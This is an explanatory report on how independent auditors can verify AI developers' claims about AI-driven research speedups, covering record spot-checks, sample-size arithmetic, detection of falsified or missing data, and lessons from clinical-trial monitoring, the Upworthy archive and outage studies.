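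METR objected to the wording of the August 2026 report, not to the count. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic was also less certain in the private version. It thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

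The public sentence was true of the central estimate, 1.97. But that is only 1.5% below 2, and no measurement of research speed is nearly that precise. A reader of the public text could not tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at double the pre-AI pace. The threshold applies only if AI plausibly caused the speedup, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. By early November, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

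METR needed only a few summary figures to correct the August wording, but the February error was visible only in the individual answers. Neither kind of access guarantees agreement about what the evidence means. In its later assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. An uplift study leaves less to interpret, but its report can still mislead if it gives only a verdict such as "below 1.5". The auditor should publish the estimate and its interval to two decimal places, next to any sentence the developer writes about them.

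## Spot-checking individual records

A person or a program can enter 90 minutes in a timing log for a task that took more or less time, and rebuilding the table won't reveal the false entry. To find false entries, the auditor picks some of the 200 tasks and compares the study's record of each one with separate evidence of what the researcher did.

### What to compare with what

| Study record | Evidence to compare it with | Harmless reason for a mismatch | Warning sign |
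|---|---|---|---|
| Active human hours | Screen recordings, activity in the code editor, times of the researcher's messages to the model | The researcher worked out a problem on paper | Recorded hours fall short of the evidence mostly in one arm |
| Task finished | Code merged into the company's codebase, and the completion test written before the draw | Colleagues are still reviewing the code | The merged code fails the test |
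| Assigned model | The model servers' records of which version answered | The researcher briefly opened the wrong window | Most requests during the task went to the other model |

Evidence used to check a record should come from a different system. If the timer calculates active hours from keystrokes in the editor, comparing those hours with the editor's log will reveal very little, because the same fault would affect both. Message times from the model servers are better evidence, and a screen recording is better still, since forging hours of video that fit the code history is much harder than editing a number.

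In METR's first trial, Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 25% using the length of screen recordings and 24% using the hours developers reported for the same tasks. When they studied how developers spent their time, they kept only 74 of 128 labelled recordings, dropping those that showed cheating, had technical faults or differed from the reported time by more than 20%. That was reasonable for their purpose, but an auditor has to count such cases because a spot check is meant to find them.

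The auditor can check that a task is finished by running the completion test on the merged code, and can check the recorded hours against the dates of the code changes. If the record shows 40 minutes of work on Tuesday but the researcher changed the code every day until Friday, the auditor should ask for an explanation. For tasks without code, such as writing a research plan, the auditor can use the document's editing history instead.

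The model servers' records show whether the researcher used the assigned model, but not whether they also used a rival company's chatbot. A screen recording may show that. In METR's trial, the recordings revealed AI use on 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden, and at least one of these uses was apparently accidental.

Whoever checks the hours should estimate them from the evidence before seeing the recorded figure, which could otherwise influence the estimate. *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)* (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar check, in which two data managers filled in the trial's forms again from patients' records without seeing the original entries. This took an average of 51 minutes per patient.

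### Researchers who run several agents at once

Hours are hardest to check when a researcher runs several agents at once, which is one reason METR came to distrust the time records in its second experiment. Suppose a researcher works on two tasks from nine until noon, one with each model, and answers whichever agent needs attention. If both timers run the whole time, the study records six hours of work when the researcher worked only three.

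Dividing the time between two tasks from memory can also cause errors, because any minutes taken from one task are added to the other. If each task took 60 minutes, but ten minutes of the newest model's task are recorded under the older model's, the records show 50 and 70 minutes, a speed-up of 1.4 where there was none.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a partial solution. It uses 5,305 session logs to estimate how long seven METR staff members worked with Claude Code in January 2026. The method divides each day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. A window with messages in several sessions counts only once, so working in parallel sessions doesn't inflate the estimate.

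This gives a total for the day, but the example study needs hours for each task. The simplest extension is to divide each window equally among the tasks that received messages in it, and the parties should put this rule in the registration. The measure is still rough, because a five-second message can count as ten minutes of work and half an hour of silent reading counts as nothing. Leaving out reading time favors a model that writes more, just as a timer that skips long pauses does. The auditor can use screen recordings to estimate the measure's error in each arm.

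When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions may also look in the logs like messages the user typed. METR checked 100 randomly chosen messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious errors of this kind.

For researchers who have several tasks open at once, the auditor should sample half-days instead of tasks, watch the recording and divide the time among all the open tasks. The hours recorded for those tasks should add up to no more than the time the person worked. Double counting would affect some people much more than others. One METR staff member averaged at least 2.32 main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

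### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is bad, a randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − p, and n randomly chosen records are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

In a large set, 59 clean records rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, and 299 rule out a rate of 1% or more. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same numbers. METR's 100 clean messages rule out an error rate of about 3% or more, but only for that one user.

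A smaller set needs fewer checks, because each record the auditor clears leaves fewer that could be bad. In the example study, if the auditor checks 51 of the 200 records and all are clean, that is enough to rule out ten or more bad ones (5%). Ruling out two or more (1%) takes 155 clean records, at which point the auditor might as well check all 200.

A few wrong entries will hardly change the result, so the auditor doesn't need to find every mistake. It is more useful to ask how many records a developer would have to falsify to change the study's conclusion.

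### How many false records turn 1.2 into 1.5

Suppose the developer wants to report a speed-up of 1.5 instead of 1.2. The analysis compares average log hours, so the average for the newest model has to fall by ln(1.5/1.2), or 0.223. Across 100 records, that is a total of 22.3. Halving the hours on one record lowers its log by 0.693, so the developer would have to halve the hours on about 32 records.

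If the auditor checks 10 of the 100 records at random, the chance of missing all 32 is

(68/100) × (67/99) × … × (59/91) ≈ 0.017

The auditor therefore has a 98% chance of catching at least one. The developer can do better by telling fewer but bigger lies:

| Change to the newest model's records | False records needed | Chance of catching one with 10 checks | With 25 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the hours | 32 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
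| Divide the hours by ten | 10 | 67% | 95% |
| Enter three minutes for the longest tasks | 4 | 35% | 69% |

The registered code accepts no time shorter than three minutes. Without that minimum, the developer could change the result even more by altering a single record, because the logarithm of a time falls without bound as the time approaches zero.

The auditor has to check both arms, because doubling the hours on 32 older-model records has the same effect as halving them on 32 newest-model records. If the developer falsifies 16 records in each arm, checking ten per arm has a 97% chance of catching at least one. A developer that wants to hide the speed-up can instead double the hours on about 26 of the newest model's records, and ten checks in that arm have a 96% chance of catching at least one of those.

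All these figures are correct only if the auditor recognizes every false record it checks. If it recognizes only half of them, the chance of catching at least one of ten false records with ten checks falls from 67% to about 41%.

An auditor who checks records one at a time can miss small, consistent lies. If the developer understates every time in the newest-model arm by 20%, a speed-up of 1.2 becomes 1.5, but each record might still pass if the auditor tolerates differences of up to 20%. The auditor should therefore count the records that fail and also compare the average discrepancy between the two arms. Suppose honest records differ from the auditor's estimates by about 15% in either direction. With ten checks per arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is about 0.067 on the log scale. A uniform understatement of 20% in one arm is more than three times that, so ten checks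 per arm would probably reveal it.

### Choosing the sample after the records are locked

If the developer knows which ten records the auditor will check, it can leave those alone and falsify 32 of the other 90. The chance of catching it drops from 98% to zero. The auditor should therefore choose the sample only after both sides have recorded the fingerprint of the final extract. The screen recordings also need fingerprints by then, or the developer could alter them to match the false entries. The auditor can draw the random part of the sample from a public beacon, as with the assignment of models, so that nobody can accuse it of targeting particular researchers.

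The developer has to keep the evidence for all 200 tasks until the draw. Some will probably be missing anyway, as Lane and colleagues could obtain only 90% of the patient records they asked for. Missing evidence should count as a failed check unless another source confirms the entry. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have lost the recording whenever the auditor picked a false record. To hide 32 false records in an arm this way, a developer would have to claim to have lost about three of every ten recordings, which would itself look suspicious.

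Screen recordings may also capture private messages and secret research, so they should stay on the AI developer's servers, where the auditor can watch them on site. The AI developer can delete them on an agreed date. The software developers in METR's trial generally reported that recording their screens and keeping notes did not inconvenience them much.

Random checks are a poor way to find four false records, but an auditor could find them easily by checking the shortest and longest times. With the newest model, a typical task in the example takes 200 minutes, and the shortest of 100 honestly recorded tasks would take about 20. Four false entries of three minutes would be the shortest in the arm, so an auditor who checked the five shortest would find them all. The auditor should also check the longest times, because inflating the older model's times would help a developer just as much.

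A more careful developer would shorten the recorded times of the longest tasks only until they looked ordinary. The ten longest tasks with the newest model take about 16 hours each, and a tenth of that is about an hour and a half, which would not stand out. But the researchers estimated each task's hours before the draw, and they will have expected most of these tasks to be long. The auditor should therefore also check the records that differ most from the estimates.

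For the example study, a sensible sample might contain ten random tasks from each arm, the five shortest and five longest in each arm, and the ten whose times differ most from their estimates. That makes 50 tasks, or fewer if some qualify twice. The auditor should report the random part separately, because only that part can be used to estimate the error rate among the other records.

### What record checks find in clinical trials

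Medical researchers have long compared trial databases with the hospital records behind them, a practice called source data verification. Traditionally, monitors travel to each hospital and check nearly every entry. These visits can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

In clinical trials, checking records against their original sources corrects very little of the data. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,168 trials and found that these checks led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data. All methods together corrected 3.7%. The researchers worked for drug companies and a trial software firm, and drug companies save money if they can check less. A low correction rate can also mean that the monitors missed a lot. But an academic study, *The Value of Source Data Verification in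 a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012), had a similar result. It compared one trial's results with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues, most of the errors were random copying mistakes that did not differ systematically between the arms, and correcting them left the main conclusions unchanged. Even full verification missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

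Random copying mistakes should be rare in an uplift study, because software writes most of the records. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar conclusion for medicine. The auditor can therefore spend less time looking for typing errors and more time checking whether people followed the rules. When Sheetz and colleagues classified 1,376 serious findings from drug companies' internal audits, 11.4% concerned source data verification, while 39.2% concerned the broader review of whether the hospital's documents were adequate and its staff had followed the protocol. In an uplift study, such a review might reveal researchers who start the timer late or accept sloppier work from one model.

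Checking entries against their sources also can't reveal something that nobody entered. In Sheetz and colleagues' data, up to 11.8% of the side effects were added to the database within a week after a monitor's check, though some would have been added then anyway. An uplift study's auditor should therefore run some checks in the opposite direction, by picking random hours from the model servers' logs and looking for the task each belongs to. If an hour of work belongs to no task, it may be missing from the study.

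The best evidence on how much checking is enough comes from ADAMON, a study that randomly assigned 213 hospitals and clinics in 11 academic trials to one of two monitoring methods (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). In one group, monitors verified all the data for every patient. In the other, they concentrated on the main risks and usually checked only a sample of patients. Independent auditors who didn't know which method a site had used then examined the files of 1,618 patients.

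Brosteanu and colleagues found at least one serious violation of trial rules for 64.2% of the patients under full monitoring and 59.2% under targeted monitoring. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, they found almost no difference between the methods, although full monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site. They estimate that full monitoring could lower the share of patients with violations by at most 8.2 percentage points.

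So checking everything was probably a waste of money in these trials, but violations were very common under both methods. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame trial rules that were too complicated or ambiguous, which checking can't fix. Full monitoring did help with missing reports. Among serious medical events that hospitals had reported late or not at all, 18% were still unreported under full monitoring and 31% under targeted monitoring.

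ADAMON also gives a rough idea of how often checkers recognize a problem. Monitors and auditors both examined the consent records of 1,402 patients, and at least one of them found a problem in 508 cases. The monitors found 432 of these, or 85%. At that rate, ten checks would have about a 60% chance of catching at least one of ten false records, instead of 67%. A deliberate forgery is probably harder to spot than a missing date on a consent form. The review *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* notes that few studies have measured the accuracy of such checks.

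*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, found only eight studies that compared monitoring methods. In one of them, serious problems were found for 6.4% of patients at sites that received annual visits and 3.8% at sites that did not. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen and Huppler Hullsiek, 2020) reports that the visits cost over $2 million and uncovered no fraud. That is only modestly reassuring, because an AI company has a larger stake in its result than most hospitals do. Sheetz and colleagues cite the view that statistical checks across a whole data set detect falsification better than checks of single records.

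The evidence that warning signs help monitors find problems is weak. In two studies that Cochrane combined, monitors found serious problems 1.83 times as often on visits prompted by warning signs as on other visits, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55. This is a good reason to check a random sample of records as well as those with extreme values.

### When a check fails

The registration should also specify what will happen if a record fails. Many failures have innocent explanations, such as a laptop that went to sleep while the timer was running. But the auditor can't assume that a bad record in the sample is the only one in the study. One false record in a random sample of ten is consistent with as many as 38 false records among the 100 in that arm, which is more than enough to raise a result of 1.2 to 1.5.

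The first response is therefore to widen the sample. In ADAMON's targeted arm, monitors in the riskier trials verified key data for at least 20% of a site's patients, and for at least 50% if the site had noticeable problems. In the *Study protocol* for a trial of tuberculosis tests in Mozambique and Tanzania, monitors check the records of three to five randomly chosen patients per clinic, and draw more if they have over five queries about any patient. An uplift auditor might check 25 more records in the affected arm after one unexplained failure, and all 200 after a second. It should also check every task by the researcher involved and every record from the same faulty software. ADAMON's auditors needed an average of 2.6 hours per patient. At that pace, checking all 200 tasks would take one person about 13 weeks, which is slow but affordable for an AI company.

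Deleting the bad records an auditor finds can leave much of the fraud's effect in place. Suppose the developer divided the hours by ten on the newest model's ten longest tasks, which raises the measured speed-up from 1.2 to about 1.51. If the auditor deletes those ten records, the result is still about 1.43, because that model's arm no longer includes its longest tasks. It is better to replace each false time with one estimated from the recording, or to treat it as missing under the registered rule if no good evidence exists.

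The auditor should still rerun the analysis without the affected records to see how much the result depends on them. If all the bad records come from one researcher, the auditor can leave out all of that person's work in both arms. This is fairer than deleting only the false entries, provided the draw gave each researcher five tasks with each model, and it loses little precision. The report should show the original, corrected and reduced estimates together.

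The auditor's opinion is its published statement that readers can rely on the result. Even after correcting the bad records, the auditor should withhold this opinion if someone falsified records deliberately, if too much evidence is missing, or if the conclusion depends on how the bad records are treated. It should still publish the estimate, the number of records it checked and its reasons for withholding the opinion. Otherwise a developer could keep a valid result it disliked from being published by spoiling a few records.

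## Checking a study after it has finished

All the controls described so far need an auditor in place before the first task begins. But an auditor may arrive late, for example when a developer has already published a speed-up and a regulator wants to know whether to believe it. A late auditor can't change how the developer ran the study, so the first job is to find out which records survive and make sure nobody deletes them.

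### What survives in each design

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the one that leaves the most to check.

| Design | What a late auditor can verify | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with a committed seed | The arm of every task, and which tasks are missing | The true hours, if nobody kept recordings or message logs |
| Randomized, with system logs only | Which model answered each request, and how many tasks remain in each arm | Tasks that left no record, and any earlier draws that the developer threw away |
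| Staggered release, with dated access records | When each team got the model, and its output before and after | Why some teams went first, unless the company drew lots and kept the result |
| Unplanned outage | When the model failed, and who had been using it | How people would work if they had time to adapt |
| Usage trends | Spending, agent hours and merged code in each month | How much of the growth would have happened anyway |
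| Staff survey | Who answered, when, and to which question | Whether the answers were right |

OpenAI's figures on agent spending and running time belong in the fifth row, however accurate they are.

A badly run study can provide weaker evidence than its design usually does. If managers gave a new model first to the teams with the most promising projects, those teams would make more progress than the others even if the model had no effect. An outage is better in this respect because nobody chooses who loses the model.

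### Redrawing the assignment

With a committed seed, the auditor reruns the original program on the original task list and compares the result with the model servers' records. The software version and task order must also match the original, since a change in either can produce a different draw. These details are easy to record. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026), a study of hospital data, drew 1,000 of 12,130 records at random and reported the software, the type of random number generator, the seed (12,345) and the sorting rule. Anyone with access to the same records can use these details to repeat the draw.

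A seed that the developer reveals only after the study is weaker evidence than one it committed to beforehand. If the seed reproduces all 200 assignments, the program almost certainly made them, because 200 coin flips can come out in about 10^60 ways and no seed is likely to match a made-up list. But the developer may have tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best, and only a commitment made before the study rules that out.

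Without a seed, the auditor can still compare the arms on characteristics fixed before the draw, such as the researchers' estimates of each task's hours. Characteristics determined later are unsuitable because the model may have changed them. For instance, tasks assigned to the newest model might contain more code just because that model writes more.

This comparison can also reveal missing tasks, though not reliably. Suppose researchers abandoned the 30 longest tasks with the older model and the two longest with the newest. Suppose also that their estimates vary about as much as the actual hours and have a correlation of 0.7 with them. The estimates for the remaining tasks will then be about a quarter shorter for the older model than for the newest. A test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about 60% of the time.

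### 98 finished tasks against 70

A simpler test just counts the tasks in each arm. People who run experiments on websites call it a test for sample ratio mismatch, meaning that the arms differ in size by more than chance would explain. Suppose the auditor finds 98 finished tasks for the newest model and 70 for the older one, and knows only that a fair coin decided each assignment. With 168 tasks, each arm should have about 84. The chi-squared statistic takes each arm's gap from the expected number, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds the results:

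(98 − 84)²/84 + (70 − 84)²/84 ≈ 4.7

Chance alone produces a value this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03). That is a good reason to ask the developer questions, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The test also misses smaller losses. If one arm finished 98 tasks and the other 90, chi-squared would be only about 0.3, although 12 of the 200 tasks are missing. If both arms finished 85, it would be zero, even if one arm had lost its longest tasks and the other its shortest.

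If the registration fixed 100 tasks per arm, the auditor knows that two are missing from one arm and 30 from the other, but not which tasks they are. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 15 million studies if tasks were equally likely to be finished with either model.

If an outside auditor had held the assignment list since the draw, it would show all 32 missing tasks, who submitted each one, and how long they expected it to take. An auditor who arrives after the study has finished could then ask those researchers what happened, look for half-finished work in the code history, and put bounds on the effect of the missing times.

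Even a modest mismatch in group sizes can make the worse option look better. lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a real website test that was supposed to split visitors evenly between an old page and a new one. The old page recorded 9,463 visitors, of whom 2.48% did what the site wanted, and the new page recorded 7,681, of whom 2.51% did. The new page looked slightly better, but it took about five seconds longer to load, which disrupted the tracking. If the 1,782 missing visitors all gave up on the new page, its true rate was about 2.04%, which is 18% worse than the old page's.

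Comparing the sizes of the arms is easy, but lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* warns that finding out why they are unequal is often very hard and takes a long time.

### How outsiders found a fault in Upworthy's experiments

Upworthy, an American media company, tested the headlines and images for every article by showing each visitor to its website a randomly chosen version and counting the clicks. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the records of 32,487 of these experiments, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015 and assigned visitors to versions about 538 million times.

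Like an auditor who arrives after a study has finished, the archive's creators had not run any of the experiments. They interviewed seven current and former employees, read the code that made the random assignments, ran simulations and checked the balance of the sample, but none of this exposed the fault.

Two outside scholars, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, later pointed out that in some experiments the versions had reached suspiciously unequal numbers of visitors. With so many experiments, a test at the 5% level would flag about 1,600 sound ones by chance, so a few uneven cases proved little. But Matias recounts that when the team plotted the suspicious experiments by date, they saw a clear pattern that started in June 2013 and ended in January 2014.

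Upworthy's former engineers couldn't identify a code change that would explain the imbalance, but they suspected the cache, which another company, Cloudflare, provided. A cache stores ready-made copies of web pages so that a site doesn't have to build the page for every visit. The team's best guess is that the cache fetched a page with one headline, served it to everyone until the copy expired, and then fetched a page with another. Upworthy's code did choose headlines at random, but readers would have seen whichever one was in the cache. The imbalance also varied with the hour at which an experiment began, as it would if this explanation were right. Nobody could confirm it because the cache's old settings were unavailable.

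*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, published in December 2024, reports that the fault may have affected 7,004 experiments, or 22% of the total. The team advised researchers to treat these experiments as not randomized and added a column to the data that marks them. Nobody can repair them because the archive contains only totals for each version, with no record of who saw what and when.

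The other 25,483 experiments are still usable. The team alerted seven groups of scientists who had published causal research using the archive, and the groups repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments. One group had used 24,333 pairs of headlines to study which kinds of wording attract clicks, and its new results were almost identical to the old ones. To Matias's knowledge, the fault did not materially change any published finding.

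A developer with a single study of 200 tasks could not count on the same luck. If a fault affected 22% of the tasks, 156 would remain, and the interval around 1.2 would widen to 0.90–1.59.

The Upworthy case suggests that an auditor who arrives after a study has finished should check more than the assignment code, because a cache or backup server can give a researcher a different model version from the one the code assigned. The model servers' records of which version answered are better evidence of what the researcher got. The case also shows why a developer should publish the size of every arm. Outsiders could not have noticed the imbalance if the archive had listed only click rates.

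### Signs of invented data

Sometimes the data are made up. In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about a US company that had supposedly given AI tools to more than 1,000 materials researchers in a randomized trial. Researchers with the tools reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data".

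The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* lists warning signs that readers could have noticed earlier. Every outcome improved clearly, which rarely happens in a real trial. Few companies employ so many materials researchers, and it seemed odd for one to give such valuable data to a first-year student. The blog concludes that the author probably fabricated the data, which goes further than MIT's statement. The paper did not name the company, so readers couldn't ask it about the study. An AI developer's auditor can question the developer directly, and should begin by confirming with the staff who ran the systems that the study took place.

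Several statistical tests can help check a finished study. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes one, GRIM, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 researchers rate a model in whole points, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported 7.43 is either a mistake or made up.

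People who invent trials also tend to make the arms too similar at the start, or sometimes too different, according to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*. In an honest random draw, the chance that ten unrelated characteristics all differ between the arms by less than their median expected difference is about one in 1,000. Before suspecting fabrication, the auditor should check whether the developer stratified the draw, which also makes the arms similar.

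Copying also leaves traces in the data. *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)* reports that the spreadsheet behind one trial of ivermectin, a supposed treatment for COVID-19, contained repeating blocks of data.

AI models make better but still imperfect forgeries. Momosaki and colleagues gave three models the averages and spreads of the variables for 1,000 hip fracture patients and had each invent 1,000 more. The best set matched the averages almost exactly, but correlations between variables differed from the real ones by about 0.1 on average, and in one case by 0.71. An auditor could therefore check whether estimates, messages and hours are related in the usual way. The fake data wasn't meant to fool anyone, however, and a determined forger could probably do better.

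These tests work best on individual records. Mo and colleagues report that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* found false data in 44% of the 153 trials for which the editors analyzed individual patient data. A test of the starting characteristics in 5,087 trials flagged only about 1.6% of those that journals had not retracted. The two groups of trials were different, so access to individual records explains only part of this gap. None of the tests would be likely to catch a developer that shortened 32 genuine times, because nearly everything else in the data would still be real. Finding such changes takes spot checks against other evidence.

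### Learning from a sudden loss of access

A company that never ran an experiment may still be able to estimate uplift from a model outage. Everyone loses the model at once, so the comparison doesn't depend on who chose to adopt it. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in this way. They compared Italian software developers with French and Portuguese ones (88,022 in all) and found that the ban reduced Italians' coding activity by 6.4%.

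Bonabi and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of the same ban, which compared the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall effect. The longer period is probably better, because a piece of software can take weeks to write.

Outages are easy to date. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) takes 21 full ChatGPT outages from OpenAI's own incident reports and compares share trading during each with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. Singapore Management University describes related research in which trading volume fell by roughly 10% during ChatGPT outages. An auditor could apply the same method to an AI company's internal incident log and code history.

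Outages are frequent enough to study. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that days of severe disruption at four major AI apps rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

A two-hour outage can show that a company's researchers rely on a model, but it gives a poor estimate of uplift because it mostly measures the effect of interruption. Researchers may read papers until the model returns and then catch up in the evening, which makes the model look less useful than it is. Or they may lose half-finished work, which makes it look more useful. Overload can also cause outages, so they may cluster in unusually busy weeks.

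### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged code changes per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. By April 2026, active developers were each proposing 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025. A company could truthfully publish that figure, and many readers would assume it measured the effect of AI.

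He et al.'s main estimate of the effect is 1.46. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in each developer's output after they started using AI and subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone equally, such as a company-wide push to split work into smaller changes. It also accounts for early adopters having always been more productive. However, it can't separate the effect of AI from that of a big project that a developer began in the same month.

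The estimate also depends on the statistical model. Without an adjustment for each calendar month, it rises from 1.46 to 1.72. When He and colleagues averaged the effect over the whole period after adoption, their simplest model gave 1.42. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods give estimates that are too low because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the calendar instead of to AI. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the records. The company could have made this possible to test by choosing at random, in advance, who got the tools first.

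The records do help test other explanations for the gain. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The records also show that the share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, a drawback that the target did not account for.

The company's logs did not record which AI model was used, so they can't show which one helped. He et al. looked for a jump in output after each of three model releases, but found an equally large jump after a fake release date they had invented as a check. An auditor brought in after the study to compare the newest model with last year's would have the same problem with such logs.

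An increase in merged code may also overstate the increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but raised the amount of released software by much less. To estimate a researcher's output from such counts, an analyst has to assume how much the extra code is worth, as Kwa did for Anthropic.

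### An upper bound from session logs

In its February 2026 analysis, METR used ordinary records, the logs of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions, to estimate how much time AI saved them. The logs showed roughly how long people had worked, but not how long the same work would have taken without AI. So Amy Deng, who did the analysis, had a language model read summaries of the sessions and estimate the hours an experienced engineer would have needed. Dividing these estimates by the time people spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

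Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, partly because people with AI do work they would otherwise skip. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a sample of eight code changes. The logs also leave out meetings and everything else people do without AI, so the gain over a whole day is smaller.

The language model's estimates were also mostly too high, though typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates Deng compared them with. Epoch AI, which used a similar method, also calls its result an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

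An auditor who arrives after the study has finished could repeat this analysis on a developer's logs, since METR published its instructions to the language model. If the upper bound for a group of researchers were 1.5, AI probably didn't double their output, and knowing that could be enough for a risk report. A bound of 13 would rule out almost nothing. Even a low bound could be wrong if the researchers gained more from AI tools that the logs don't cover.

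### Gaps that no later test can close

If the developer registered no analysis plan, an auditor who arrives after the study has finished can run every reasonable analysis and publish the range of results. The choice of analysis hardly matters if every estimated speed-up is between 1.15 and 1.25, but it matters a great deal if the estimates range from 1.14 to 1.42. In that case, no record can show which analysis the developer would have chosen before it knew the results.

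Unreported studies are just as hard to rule out. The access system's history might show that the company once blocked half of its researchers from using its newest model, which would suggest an unreported experiment. But finding no such record doesn't prove there was no other study, especially if the company has deleted old logs or ran the comparison on separate machines.

Tasks that researchers never submitted, such as those that developers withheld from METR's second experiment, leave even less evidence. An auditor can search old task trackers for work from the same weeks, but will probably find only some of the missing tasks.

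The auditor can also ask researchers how long their work would have taken with the older model. But in the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers who answered a similar question after finishing their tasks got even the direction of the effect wrong. Asking sooner probably wouldn't help much, because someone who did a task with the newest model has no memory of doing it with the older one.
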